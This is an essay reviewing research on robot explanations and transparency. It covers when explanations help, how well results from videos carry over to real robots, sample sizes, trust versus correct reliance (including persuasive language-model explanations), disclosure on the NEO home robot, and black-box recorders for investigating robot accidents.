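*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) found a similar pattern with a robot doing daily cleaning tasks in a kitchen. The more an action surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation. They preferred a short one that stated the robot's intention and the circumstances behind it, such as "I'm leaving this cup because it's still full." The paper also proposes a way for a robot to identify its own surprising actions. Adapting explanations to those actions would be much safer than adapting them to a guess about the owner's personality, because it doesn't require profiling anyone.

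The kind of explanation and its timing also matter. In *Influence of Different Explanation Types* (2024), a study of robot navigation, people gave high ratings to explanations that named the constraint on the robot and low ratings to apologetic ones. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues found in *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024) that explanations seemed more understandable and timely when the robot pointed out a problem in advance than when it explained a failure afterwards. Amar Halilovic, who studies robot navigation, says in Robohub's *Interview with Amar Halilovic* (2025) that the explanations people expect depend on how urgent the situation is and whether the robot has failed. If a robot suddenly blocks a hospital corridor, people probably want it to move before explaining why it stopped there.

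If these findings hold up, a common rule about when to explain could work for most people, which would help with required disclosures. But the findings mainly concern what people say they want. Han, Yanco and Phillips, in *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, also relied on video, showing 366 people a robot told to hand over a cup just out of its reach. People watching a stranger's robot on a screen lose nothing if it makes a mistake, and they may want more or less explanation when a robot is handling their own cup.

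### From videos to real robots

R5 provides the best evidence that a gain found with video can also hold with a real robot. Its live display helped visitors at the science centre about as much as it had helped online viewers.

Signals transferred less well. Schreiter and colleagues tested five messages on two versions of a wheeled robot, one with a strip of coloured lights and one with a small humanoid mounted on top that used speech and gesture. The messages were that the robot was working normally, was calling for attention, was about to turn, had an error or was stuck behind an obstacle. To announce a turn, the lights swept across the strip in yellow, while the humanoid turned its head, pointed and said "Turning left." People picked each signal's meaning from a list and rated how hard the signal was to understand.

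People found the humanoid's messages clearer and more intuitive than the lights. In the museum, both versions were harder to understand than on video, especially the lights, and people were less confident about what the messages meant. A maker who had tested only with videos would have been right to choose the humanoid's messages but would have overestimated how well the lights work. One difficulty with the lights is that pulsing red meant either an internal error or a blocked path. A passer-by can fix a blocked path but probably not an internal error.

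Schreiter and colleagues can't attribute the whole drop to the robot's physical presence, because online viewers could replay each clip, while museum visitors saw each message live in groups of 5 to 30. The researchers had also screened off the museum area to reduce distractions, so the drop might be larger in an ordinary corridor.

People also behave differently when they have to ask for an explanation themselves. *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (Stange and Kopp, 2023) describes a study in which 97 people watched six videos of surprising robot behaviour, paired with spoken explanations. The explanations made every behaviour easier to understand except the one that was already clearest. But when people met a robot that explained itself on request, they hesitated to ask, even though the researchers had told them to. People who never ask for an explanation can't benefit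 from it, so the gain in a home may be far smaller than in a study that shows everyone the explanation.

Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, went further and left a robot unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for 32 hours over four days. It greeted passers-by, and anyone who approached could take a short test on its tablet. The tablet showed a photo of the robot's latest decision with one of three texts:

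- a plain description, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me"
- the same description with a reason, such as that Person A was looking at the robot
- the description and reason, plus what the robot would have done otherwise

Participants then predicted what the robot would do if another person were also there. They scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The average score was 0.06 with the plain description, 0.23 with the reason and 0.03 with the longer explanation.

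Love and colleagues report that the reason significantly improved predictions, but this is hard to reconcile with the averages. The difference is 0.17, but individual scores varied so much that the uncertainty in that difference (its standard error) is about 0.23, so a simple comparison of the two averages would be far from statistically significant. The longer explanation did no better than none, perhaps because it gave people too much to take in. The method is still excellent, because it tested real people on a decision the robot had just made, with an explanation the robot had generated itself. The result needs repeating with many more people, preferably including some who aren't students.

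### Weeks of use

The entrance-hall experiment excluded 23 of its 115 participants because they had already interacted with the robot. This was sensible for a study of first encounters, but those 23 were more like robot owners than anyone who stayed in the sample.

The gain from explanations could shrink over several weeks because people who don't receive them work out what the robot does. After watching it leave full cups for two weeks, most owners would guess the rule. The gain could also grow if each explanation helps people understand the next one. Owners might also stop listening. A single-session study can't distinguish between these possibilities, and neither can a survey that compares novices with experienced users.

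The robot may change as well. After a software update or further learning, it might start emptying cups into the sink, and even an owner who had understood it perfectly would then be wrong about what it does. Owners who have stopped listening to its explanations may be the last to notice. Long-term studies therefore need to include a change in the robot's behaviour and measure how quickly people notice it.

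### Different robot bodies

In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots, with 60 people per robot. Participants read about household tasks the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect from it. The researchers counted how many of the 1,800 explanations implied that the robot had a mind, for example by saying that it knew, wanted or saw something.

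| Robot | Human-likeness, 0 to 100 | Explanations implying a mind |
|---|---|---|
| HSR, a wheeled robot with one arm | 10 | 64% |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 46 | 72% |
| Nadine, a lifelike copy of a woman | 97 | 74% |

The trend was statistically significant but weak. People expected HSR, a wheeled robot with one arm, to explain itself in mostly the same terms as a robot that could pass for a person in a photo. That suggests makers could use similar wording for robots with very different bodies. However, people more often expected HSR to mention sensors or scanning, and less often expected the more human-looking robots to say that their owner had told them to do something.

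The study used only one robot at each level of human-likeness, so it can't separate the effect of human-likeness from that of other differences between the robots. Participants also saw a still picture and never found out whether the explanation they expected would have helped them. They may expect wording such as "The robot knows the cup is full", but this could lead a grandparent to think the robot understands more than it does. Kopecka and Such advise against applying their results to other countries.

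An explanation method can also fail to transfer before it reaches any user, as HEXAR would on an identical-looking robot without separate modules.

### Why small studies miss differences between groups

In the earlier example, the explanation raises correct predictions by 25 points in one group and 5 in another. If the groups are the same size, the average gain is 15 points. A study large enough to detect this average gain can still be far too small to show that the groups differ.

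Suppose N people take part, and half of them, chosen at random, see the explanation. Write s² for the variance of one person's score, which measures how much scores vary between people. The average score of n people has a variance of s²/n. The gain is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people, and their variances add up:

Variance of the average gain = s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2) = 4s²/N

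To compare two equal groups, the researcher has to calculate a separate gain for each. Every average now comes from only N/4 people, so each group's gain has a variance of 8s²/N. Subtracting one gain from the other adds their variances:

Variance of the difference between gains = 8s²/N + 8s²/N = 16s²/N

This is four times the variance of the average gain, so detecting a difference as large as the average gain takes four times as many people. The numbers in the table apply when each person makes one prediction, about half of the predictions are correct without an explanation, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

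| What the study has to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average gain of 15 points | 350 |
| A difference of 20 points between the groups' gains (25 and 5) | 780 |
| A difference of 15 points, as large as the average gain | 1,400 |
| A difference of 7.5 points, half the average gain | 5,600 |

A study with 350 people would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the 20-point difference. If it found nothing, the researchers might conclude that the explanation works equally well for everyone, although it helps one group five times as much as the other. Differences are even harder to detect when the groups are uneven in size. If only a tenth of the participants belong to the second group, as might happen with a particular disability, detecting a given difference takes about 11 times as many people as detecting an average gain of that size.

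Testing each group separately causes the opposite mistake. With 175 people in each group, the 25-point gain would almost certainly be significant and the 5-point gain almost certainly wouldn't. That wouldn't show that the explanation works only for the first group. Two groups with the same true gain can also fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold by chance, so researchers have to test the difference between the two gains.

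Many robot experiments are much smaller than this. With about 30 people per version, as in the entrance hall, a study that scored answers as right or wrong could reliably detect only a gain of around 36 points or more. Even very large studies can miss sizeable differences once they divide their participants into groups. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested AI systems on 2,400 people in six countries. Across all participants, the smallest difference between two versions that it could reliably detect was 0.16 standard deviations. Within one country, each version had only about 100 people, and that threshold rose to 0.40. By the same reasoning as above, the effects in two countries would have to differ by about 0.57 standard deviations for the study to reliably detect the difference.

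A lack of significant differences between groups is weak evidence for giving everyone the same explanation, and a few scattered differences in small studies are weak evidence for tailoring explanations to each group.

### A test that would settle more

Researchers usually adjust an explanation until it works for the people and robot in front of them. A transfer test would do the reverse and fix the method before meeting anyone new:

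1. Pick an explanation method that has already worked once. Publish the program, the wording and the rule for when the robot speaks. Translators may change the language but not which facts the robot gives.
2. Recruit groups, homes and robot types that played no part in developing it.
3. In each place, randomly assign people to receive the explanation or a plain description of what the robot did. Give a third set of people a version that the robot tailors itself, using only information it could collect in an ordinary home.
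4. Stop the robot before its next action and ask people what it will do and how sure they are. Include mistakes and situations that the explanations never mentioned.
5. Ask again several weeks later.

Asking users to predict what a robot will do avoids the problems with self-rated understanding and allows a fair comparison between, say, a spoken explanation in Brazil and a written one in Germany. Researchers need to count confident wrong answers separately, as in tests of signals for pedestrians.

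The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as transfer, because otherwise almost any result could pass as a partial success. They might require, for example, that the gain in each new group be clearly more than half the original gain.

Asking each person for more predictions would make the test practical because it would need fewer people. If people's underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, having everyone make 20 predictions instead of one would reduce the number of people needed from the 1,400 in the table to about 190. But extra predictions can't replace extra homes or robots. A thousand people who all watch the same three robots provide only three examples of a robot body, so a test of transfer between bodies needs several robots of each type.

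Researchers could use videos to discard weak methods cheaply, then repeat the test on the rest with real robots. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) shows how to keep the two stages comparable. The researchers ran the live study exactly where they had filmed the videos, with the same robot behaviour, and used a camera to record whether passers-by did what the robot asked. A hidden person teleoperated the robot to keep its behaviour consistent. Teleoperation is suitable for testing a light or a gesture, but not a robot's explanations of its own decisions.

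Comparing the three versions would directly inform the dispute between common and tailored explanations. If the fixed explanation does about as well as the tailored one in every group, makers can skip the user profiles. If it fails in some groups and the tailored version restores the gain, there is a strong case for giving those groups something better than a standard "why" button. If the gain depends mostly on which robot people are watching, neither side can rely on results from other robots, and makers will have to test each new model with the people who will live with it.

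## Does transparency help people rely on robots correctly?

Sceptics about robot transparency argue that most owners would rather have a robot that clears the whole table than one that can explain why it left a cup, and that work on explanations takes engineers away from improving the gripper. Some research on trust supports them. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human-robot interaction* suggests that the way to build trust is to improve robots' performance in situations where people are unsure how reliable a robot will be. *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots* argues for explanations but accepts that they may become unnecessary or even harmful once a robot has proved reliable.

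Sceptics also worry that a fluent explanation can lead people to trust a robot more than they should. The same paper argues that explanations succeed by being plausible to the listener, and "The cup is full" can sound just as plausible when the cup is empty.

Disclosure may also have drawbacks. People have to stop and listen, and what they hear may make them less willing to help. For example, a passer-by might hold a door for a delivery robot that looks lost, but not for one that says it has replaced a courier.

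If the sceptics are right, transparency could make people happier with their robots but worse at supervising them. To test this, researchers have to measure whether people rely on robots correctly, and many robot studies measure only understanding or trust.

### Feeling informed, predicting, trusting and relying

| What a study measures | How | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | People rate statements such as "I understand the robot" | They may be wrong |
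| Predicting the robot | People say what it will do next | They may foresee a mistake and still not stop it |
| Trusting the robot | People rate their trust on a scale | The robot may not deserve it |
| Relying correctly | Researchers record whether people accept or stop each action, counting right and wrong actions separately | What people believe about the robot |

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice, and either can occur without the other. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An owner who distrusts the robot may still let it carry on because they are on the phone.

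*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a trust scale with a measure of behaviour. Rosenthal and Carter's findings in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (2020) support this. When people supervised a robot while doing a second task, changes in trust appeared in their behaviour but not in their survey answers. An explanation affected trust at first, but after several trials people who had received one trusted the robot no more than people who hadn't.

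Measures of behaviour can mislead too. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a "reliance rate", the share of all decisions in which people agreed with the system. This rate also rises when people accept more of the system's mistakes. A better measure in the same paper is how often people agree with wrong outputs.

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues that designers should now aim for an appropriate level of trust rather than the highest one.

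### When more acceptance is a bad bargain

Suppose a home robot takes the right action in 80 of 100 tasks, and its owner either accepts each action or stops it. Without explanations, the owner accepts 70% of the right actions and 70% of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises both rates to 90%. A selective explanation raises acceptance of right actions to 80% and lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 50%.

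| Result in 100 tasks | No explanation | Persuasive | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right actions accepted | 56 | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong actions stopped | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (sum of the rows above) | 62 | 74 | 74 |
| Wrong actions accepted | 14 | 18 | 10 |
| Right actions stopped | 24 | 8 | 16 |

The persuasive explanation raises correct decisions from 62 to 74 only because the robot is usually right. The owner has become no better at telling right actions from wrong ones. If a study reported only the number of correct decisions, the two explanations would look equally good, even though the owner accepts 18 errors with the persuasive explanation and 10 with the other.

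Compared with no explanation, the persuasive explanation prevents 16 needless interruptions but lets through four more errors. It is worse overall if an accepted error does more than four times as much harm as a needless interruption. If each interruption wastes 30 seconds and each error is a broken glass that takes five minutes to sweep up, the owner saves eight minutes but loses 20. If the robot hands out medicine, one extra error could outweigh years of saved time.

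In general, if the robot is right with probability p, the bargain is bad when

cost of an accepted error / cost of a needless interruption > p / (1 − p)

The limit is 4 for this robot, 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, and 1 for one that is right half the time. It doesn't depend on how much the explanation raises acceptance, so an explanation that raises acceptance equally for right and wrong actions is never the best option. If it helps overall, the owner would do even better by accepting every action without listening, which gives 80 correct decisions. If it hurts overall, the owner should be accepting fewer actions.

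### What earned trust in a bottle-opening robot

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared what makes a robot perform well with what makes people trust it. The robot learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps from 64 human demonstrations. One program planned the sequence of steps, such as push, twist and pull, and another chose actions based on the forces on the gripper. The robot tried each of five bottles 31 times. The two programs did about equally well alone and significantly better together.

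The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched the robot open a bottle once and fail once, and four groups also got an explanation. Participants rated how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted each next action from eight options.

| Explanation | Trust, 0 to 100 | Correct predictions |
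|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Live display of planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Live display of forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both live displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary after the video | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The robot's success at opening bottles depended as much on the forces it applied as on its plan. Showing people the plan significantly raised their trust and improved their predictions, but showing only the forces had no significant effect on either. A maker who chose explanations by how much they raised trust might therefore leave out the forces.

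Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction as a second measure of trust, but the text summary significantly improved predictions while trust stayed about the same. This suggests researchers should measure the two separately. The live plan raised trust by about ten points, although every group had seen the robot succeed once and fail once. Seeing a sensible plan may be a fair reason to trust a robot more, but the experiment didn't test whether the higher ratings were closer to the robot's real success rate. It also didn't measure reliance, because no participant had to decide whether to let the robot open a bottle.

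### Explanations that add almost nothing

An explanation can be true and still contain hardly any information. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi showed people videos of a robot moving and folding clothes. Both the short explanations, such as "Folding the cloth", and the detailed ones, such as "Taking one end of the cloth to fold", were captions that described the robot's action without giving a reason for it.

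The study scored transparency out of 8. Participants could earn up to six points for putting clips of the task in the right order and two for a short questionnaire on what the robot intended, what they had expected and how easy it was to tell. The average was 6.63 without captions, 7.19 with short ones and 5.75 with detailed ones. Two other versions added captions only when the robot was about to do something unexpected, and they averaged 5.95 and 6.73.

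Nair and colleagues suggest that short explanations are enough to improve transparency, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only about 58 of the 85 people recruited passed the quality checks, which left ten in the group with short captions. People without captions already scored close to the maximum, so explanations had little room to help. Someone could also put every clip in the right order without knowing whether the robot should have folded the cloth at all.

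### Persuasive explanations from language models

The newest trials measure correct reliance more directly, but they use language models' text answers instead of robots. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge a language model's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school, so most could follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

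| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

As sceptics fear, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though much more for right ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but their figures show that the summary also did both, by smaller amounts. With 25 people per group and about 100 judgements behind each percentage, a seven-point drop in accepted errors could easily be due to chance.

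The best explanation also depends on how often the system is right. If these rates applied to the robot that is right in 80 of 100 tasks, the owner would make about 68 correct decisions with the one-sided argument and 65 with the two-sided one, but would accept about 12 errors with the first and nine with the second. The two-sided version would be better if accepting an error were more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless interruption, which seems likely when a robot is handling glasses.

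Feeling informed was a poor sign that people were relying on the AI correctly. People most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model wrote that argument after the AI had answered. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

Other studies also suggest that explanations can lead to misplaced trust. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people with explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites another in which fuller explanations of medical advice raised both trust and over-reliance. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted unfaithful ones as much as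 genuine ones.

These results may overstate the danger for home robots, because an owner can often look at the cup, whereas someone who can't solve a physics problem has only the explanation to go on. But an owner who is in another room or can't see well also has little else to go on.

### Where transparency did improve decisions

People who can check a system's reasoning against the facts seem to do better. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore et al., 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, it also showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. If it had left out the rain, a careful student could see that the rain symbol was missing from its calculation.

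Among students who saw no other information about the program's confidence, the display raised acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91%. Rejection of wrong advice hardly changed, from 72% to 73%. In 100 missions, that means about 87 correct decisions instead of 82, with accepted errors staying at about seven. The students gained from the display without the drawback in the 80-in-100 example, but it didn't help them catch mistakes, even though the mistakes were on the screen.

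The same students had chosen correctly 84% of the time in practice missions without the program. The program therefore seems to have helped little until it showed its reasoning, though the students may also have improved with practice.

Results vary a good deal between experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites one by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. In another, by Gegoff and colleagues, transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable program, but they still accepted too many errors from a more reliable one. The second result is worrying for home robots, because owners may stop checking for mistakes when they become rare.

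Reviews that combine many studies have reached different conclusions. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, several reviews, including Sargent, Walters and Wickens's *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (2023), show that transparency can accompany more accurate decisions without longer decision times or higher workload. But when Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies, the results did not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average. These findings could both be right if transparency helps with some tasks and not others. Much of this research also concerns operators in fields such as air traffic control and defence, who have more reason to study a display than someone using a robot for household chores.

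*Explainable robotic systems* (2020) describes an experiment with a simulated human-robot team in which explanations improved both trust and the team's performance. The improvement in performance suggests that explanations do more than persuade people to trust the robot.

### Trust after a robot makes a mistake

People respond to mistakes they can recognise. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, describe an experiment in which 50 people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted people or pushed illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity with a forehead sensor and measured their oxytocin, a hormone involved in social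 bonding. They also asked participants how much they trusted Pepper and observed how far it influenced their decisions.

Errors by the robot Pepper reduced people's trust in it and its influence on them, whether or not it was expressive. When an expressive Pepper made errors, people's oxytocin levels rose, and those with higher levels trusted it less and took its advice less often. This correlation doesn't show that oxytocin caused the lower trust. *Expressive robots engage people more* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that expressiveness made people engage more deeply and seemed to raise their expectations.

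This is mildly reassuring about correct reliance, since people followed bad advice less often and a friendly manner didn't prevent that. But Pepper's errors were easy to notice, and it gave no explanations that might have excused them. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) is less reassuring, as it reports that people trusted an attentive robot even when it was wrong. Participants saw the robot's recommended answers before solving puzzles and weren't told whether those answers were right. A robot's social manner may win the most undeserved trust when people can't see its mistakes.

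Explanations can also protect trust when a robot does something unexpected. In an experiment by Kox (2024), a robot left its planned route, sometimes with better results than the original plan and sometimes with worse. Trust remained stable if the robot explained the deviation and fell if it didn't. Stable trust is good when the robot has a sound reason to change its route, but if it has made a mistake, a drop in trust might prompt someone to step in.

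### Costs in attention and cooperation

A robot that explained each of 100 tasks in five seconds would take up more than eight minutes of its owner's time. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations from language models can be wordy and can disrupt an interaction, especially in groups. In a busy kitchen, the disruption could matter more than a small gain in understanding.

In experiments so far, transparency has not always required more attention from users. The students choosing vehicles made correct decisions about a second faster when they could see the program's reasoning, and reported a slightly lower workload. Kox found no increase in workload. But the students had only one task and a screen designed for it. These results may not apply to a parent who has to divide their attention between cooking and listening to a robot.

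There is much less evidence about cooperation. In the closest experiment, *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 people watched a video in which Furhat, a talking robot head, tells someone to take medicine at 4 pm, although the person remembers 5 pm. In one version the robot only stated the time, while in the other it gave details from its records, mentioning an iPad and the family's shared account.

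Of the participants who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot and chose 4 pm. The figure was 73% without the details and 63% with them, but this difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues describe the overall result as a tendency towards overtrust. However, participants could not know which time was right, so the experiment does not show that they were wrong to rely on the robot.

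The details changed whom people blamed. Without them, 50% thought the person in the video was the most likely cause, for instance because that person had misremembered the time, and 5% thought someone else had changed the robot's information. With the details, 22% blamed the person in the video and 35% suspected someone else. That suspicion could lead to a sensible check, such as asking a partner about the schedule, or to a quarrel about a change that nobody made. The study doesn't show whether disclosure makes people less willing to help a robot, so it doesn't answer the question about the passer-by and the delivery robot.

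### Whether admitting uncertainty helps

Supporters of transparency reply that these problems come from explanations that only defend the robot. A robot could instead tell people when it is unsure or can't do something. Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures*, proposes this for misunderstandings and failed tasks, and suggests that a robot could use gestures as well as words. This position paper does not test whether the approach improves reliance.

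How much such warnings help depends on how well the robot can predict its own errors. Suppose the 80-in-100 robot asks its owner to check 30 tasks, which include 15 of its 20 errors. If the owner checks them perfectly and accepts everything else, only five errors get through. But if the robot picks the 30 tasks at random, they will include about six errors, and about 14 will get through, as many as with no explanation.

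Even an informative warning may not help people rely on a robot correctly. In the vehicle experiment, 67 of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Its advice was right 90% of the time at the higher rating and 60% at the lower, so 80% of its errors came with the lower rating. The students responded to the ratings, rejecting 74% of wrong advice when confidence was lower and 64% when it was higher, but they also rejected more correct advice when confidence was lower. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no ratings.

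One likely reason is that advice with a 60% chance of being right is still worth following unless a person can find the mistake. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, where confidence ratings did reduce over-reliance. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by simply rejecting it. A home robot's uncertain actions will probably be right more often than that, and its owner will have to check them.

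General warnings are less promising, because they can reduce reliance without making it more correct. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites several studies in which expressing uncertainty reduced people's reliance on language models. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of health chatbots generally did more than a standard disclaimer to lower people's trust in the chatbots relative to ordinary searching. If a vague warning lowered acceptance of the 80-in-100 robot's actions from 90% to 70%, equally for right and wrong actions, correct decisions would fall from 74 to 62 in 100.

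Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to work either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a similar vehicle experiment, the system detected when people's trust was inappropriate and told them to take their time and check the display. This did not improve their accuracy, but showing more of the program's reasoning did. Methods that force people to think before accepting advice may reduce over-reliance, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, but they take effort.

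The most useful warning for an owner would probably name something they can check quickly, such as "I can't tell whether this glass is empty." If the robot gave such warnings rarely, they would take up little attention, and people would have less reason to start ignoring them. To test this, researchers could have owners supervise a robot that sometimes makes mistakes, and compare specific warnings with vague ones and with none. They would need to count both the errors owners stop and the correct actions they interrupt.

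## Can transparency be built into robots on sale?

A researcher can program one robot to say "I can't tell whether this glass is empty," but a company that sells robots has to make the same warning work in thousands of homes, keep it accurate after every software update and pay for this work.

### What NEO tells the people around it

NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is a humanoid home robot that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that it would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, the owner can book a session in which a 1X operator guides it remotely. According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, 1X planned to reach its first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026.

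The table lists four questions people might have, with what NEO offers for each. It draws on 1X's product page (*NEO Home Robot*), details from BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, and 1X's published answers to customers, as quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025).

| Question | What NEO offers |
|---|---|
| What will it do next? | A chore schedule in the owner's phone app |
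| Why did it stop? | Rings of light on its ears that show its battery level, attention and other states |
| Is it recording? | A statement that 1X uses data from chores to improve NEO, with a choice to opt out |
| Is someone controlling it remotely? | Sessions that the owner schedules, and ears that turn blue |

1X has done the most to address remote control. Owners can end a session at any time. According to The Jerusalem Post, they can also mark areas as off limits and have the software blur people, and no operator can take over without their approval. But only the owner has these controls. A visiting grandparent has only the robot's blue ears as a signal, and has to know what blue means. Owners can also steer NEO themselves from anywhere with the app and a virtual-reality headset, so the person watching the grandparent might be a relative. A good notice would show whether a relative or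 a company operator is in control.

Recording is harder to signal because a walking robot needs its cameras all the time, so a "camera on" light would never turn off. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles, recommends a light or similar cue for when the robot records or transmits data. A guest wants to know whether anyone will see or keep the picture, and this cue comes closer to showing that.

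NEO's ears can show that it stopped because of a low battery, but not why it left a cup behind. If the owner asks, NEO's built-in language model will probably answer. But 1X's feature list doesn't mention a readable log or a function for explaining past actions, so owners can't tell whether the answer comes from the robot's records.

Sometimes the true reason for a robot's action will be that a remote operator chose it. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has admitted that remote operators would do most of the work at first. In late October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported that NEO was on sale but worked under an operator in a virtual-reality headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). If operators do most chores, new owners will see blue ears so often that they may stop noticing them. To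 answer truthfully about the cup, the robot would also need a record of who was in control at the time.

### Cheaper robots and robots in public

NEO is expensive and has attracted many questions about privacy, so it may well disclose more than other robots. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) assessed three consumer robots and found that none had consent controls consistent with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. One of them, the Hookii Neomow robot lawnmower, started sending data to servers in the United States as soon as someone switched it on. The researchers found no notice telling owners about this and no setting to limit it.

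Delivery and restaurant robots have a different problem, because most people near them never bought anything from the maker or opened its app. *Data protection and Physical AI*, a July 2026 analysis by the law firm CMS, points out that someone who meets a delivery robot on the pavement can't realistically consent to its cameras. It suggests pictograms on the robot, a light that shows when it is recording, and a QR code that leads to the full privacy notice. The same markings could tell people they are dealing with an AI, as EU law now requires in many cases.

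Buyers may also form a false idea of a robot before they own one. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small website about AI, checked ten promotional videos by six robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, and one was partly labelled. Five gave no indication of whether the robot was acting alone, and the website couldn't check the tenth, from 1X. The sample is small, and an unlabelled video may still show a robot acting alone, but viewers of the five unlabelled videos couldn't tell how much of the skill was the robot's.

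### A flight recorder for robots

Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots that would continuously record what the robot senses and its internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives the example of the humanoid Pepper, whose recorder would store its motor commands and joint positions so that an investigator could reconstruct its posture.

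The team went on to build recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MiRo, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The draft itself, by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, defines three kinds of record:

- One record identifies the robot, its maker and a person responsible for it.
- One gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest.
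- All the others hold data from the robot, such as motor positions, sensor readings, spoken commands, pictures, sound, and decisions with the reasons for them. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

The draft suggests saving motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera picture every ten. In its example, each picture is 307,200 bytes, or about 2.7 GB a day, so a 32 GB memory card would hold the last 12 days. Storage is therefore a minor cost for a robot like NEO. The two-second interval is a bigger problem. It may be short enough for a slow wheeled robot, but an arm can reach across a table and knock over a glass in less time, and the recorder would show only the arm before and after.

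The draft also makes every field in the robot's data records optional except dates, times and some bookkeeping, so a recorder could comply without storing what the robot decided or why. The draft has no dedicated field for whether the robot or a remote person was in control, although makers can add their own fields.

Accurate clocks matter too. In the draft's sample log, a user tells the robot to halt and about eleven seconds later tells it to run again, but both commands have the same time stamp, presumably because of a copying error. In a real log, this would make it look as if someone had given two contradictory orders at once.

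### What a recorder settled in a staged accident

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a recorder with volunteers who acted out a warehouse accident. "Paul", wearing a powered exoskeleton, scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Paul then went back to lifting boxes unsupervised, and a box hit him in the face. He said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, but his manager thought he had been too upset to control it.

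Two investigators, who didn't know the script, interviewed everyone and then read the log. All the readings had dropped to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, as the organisers had planned to disconnect it. Without the log, the investigators would have had to choose between Paul's account and his manager's.

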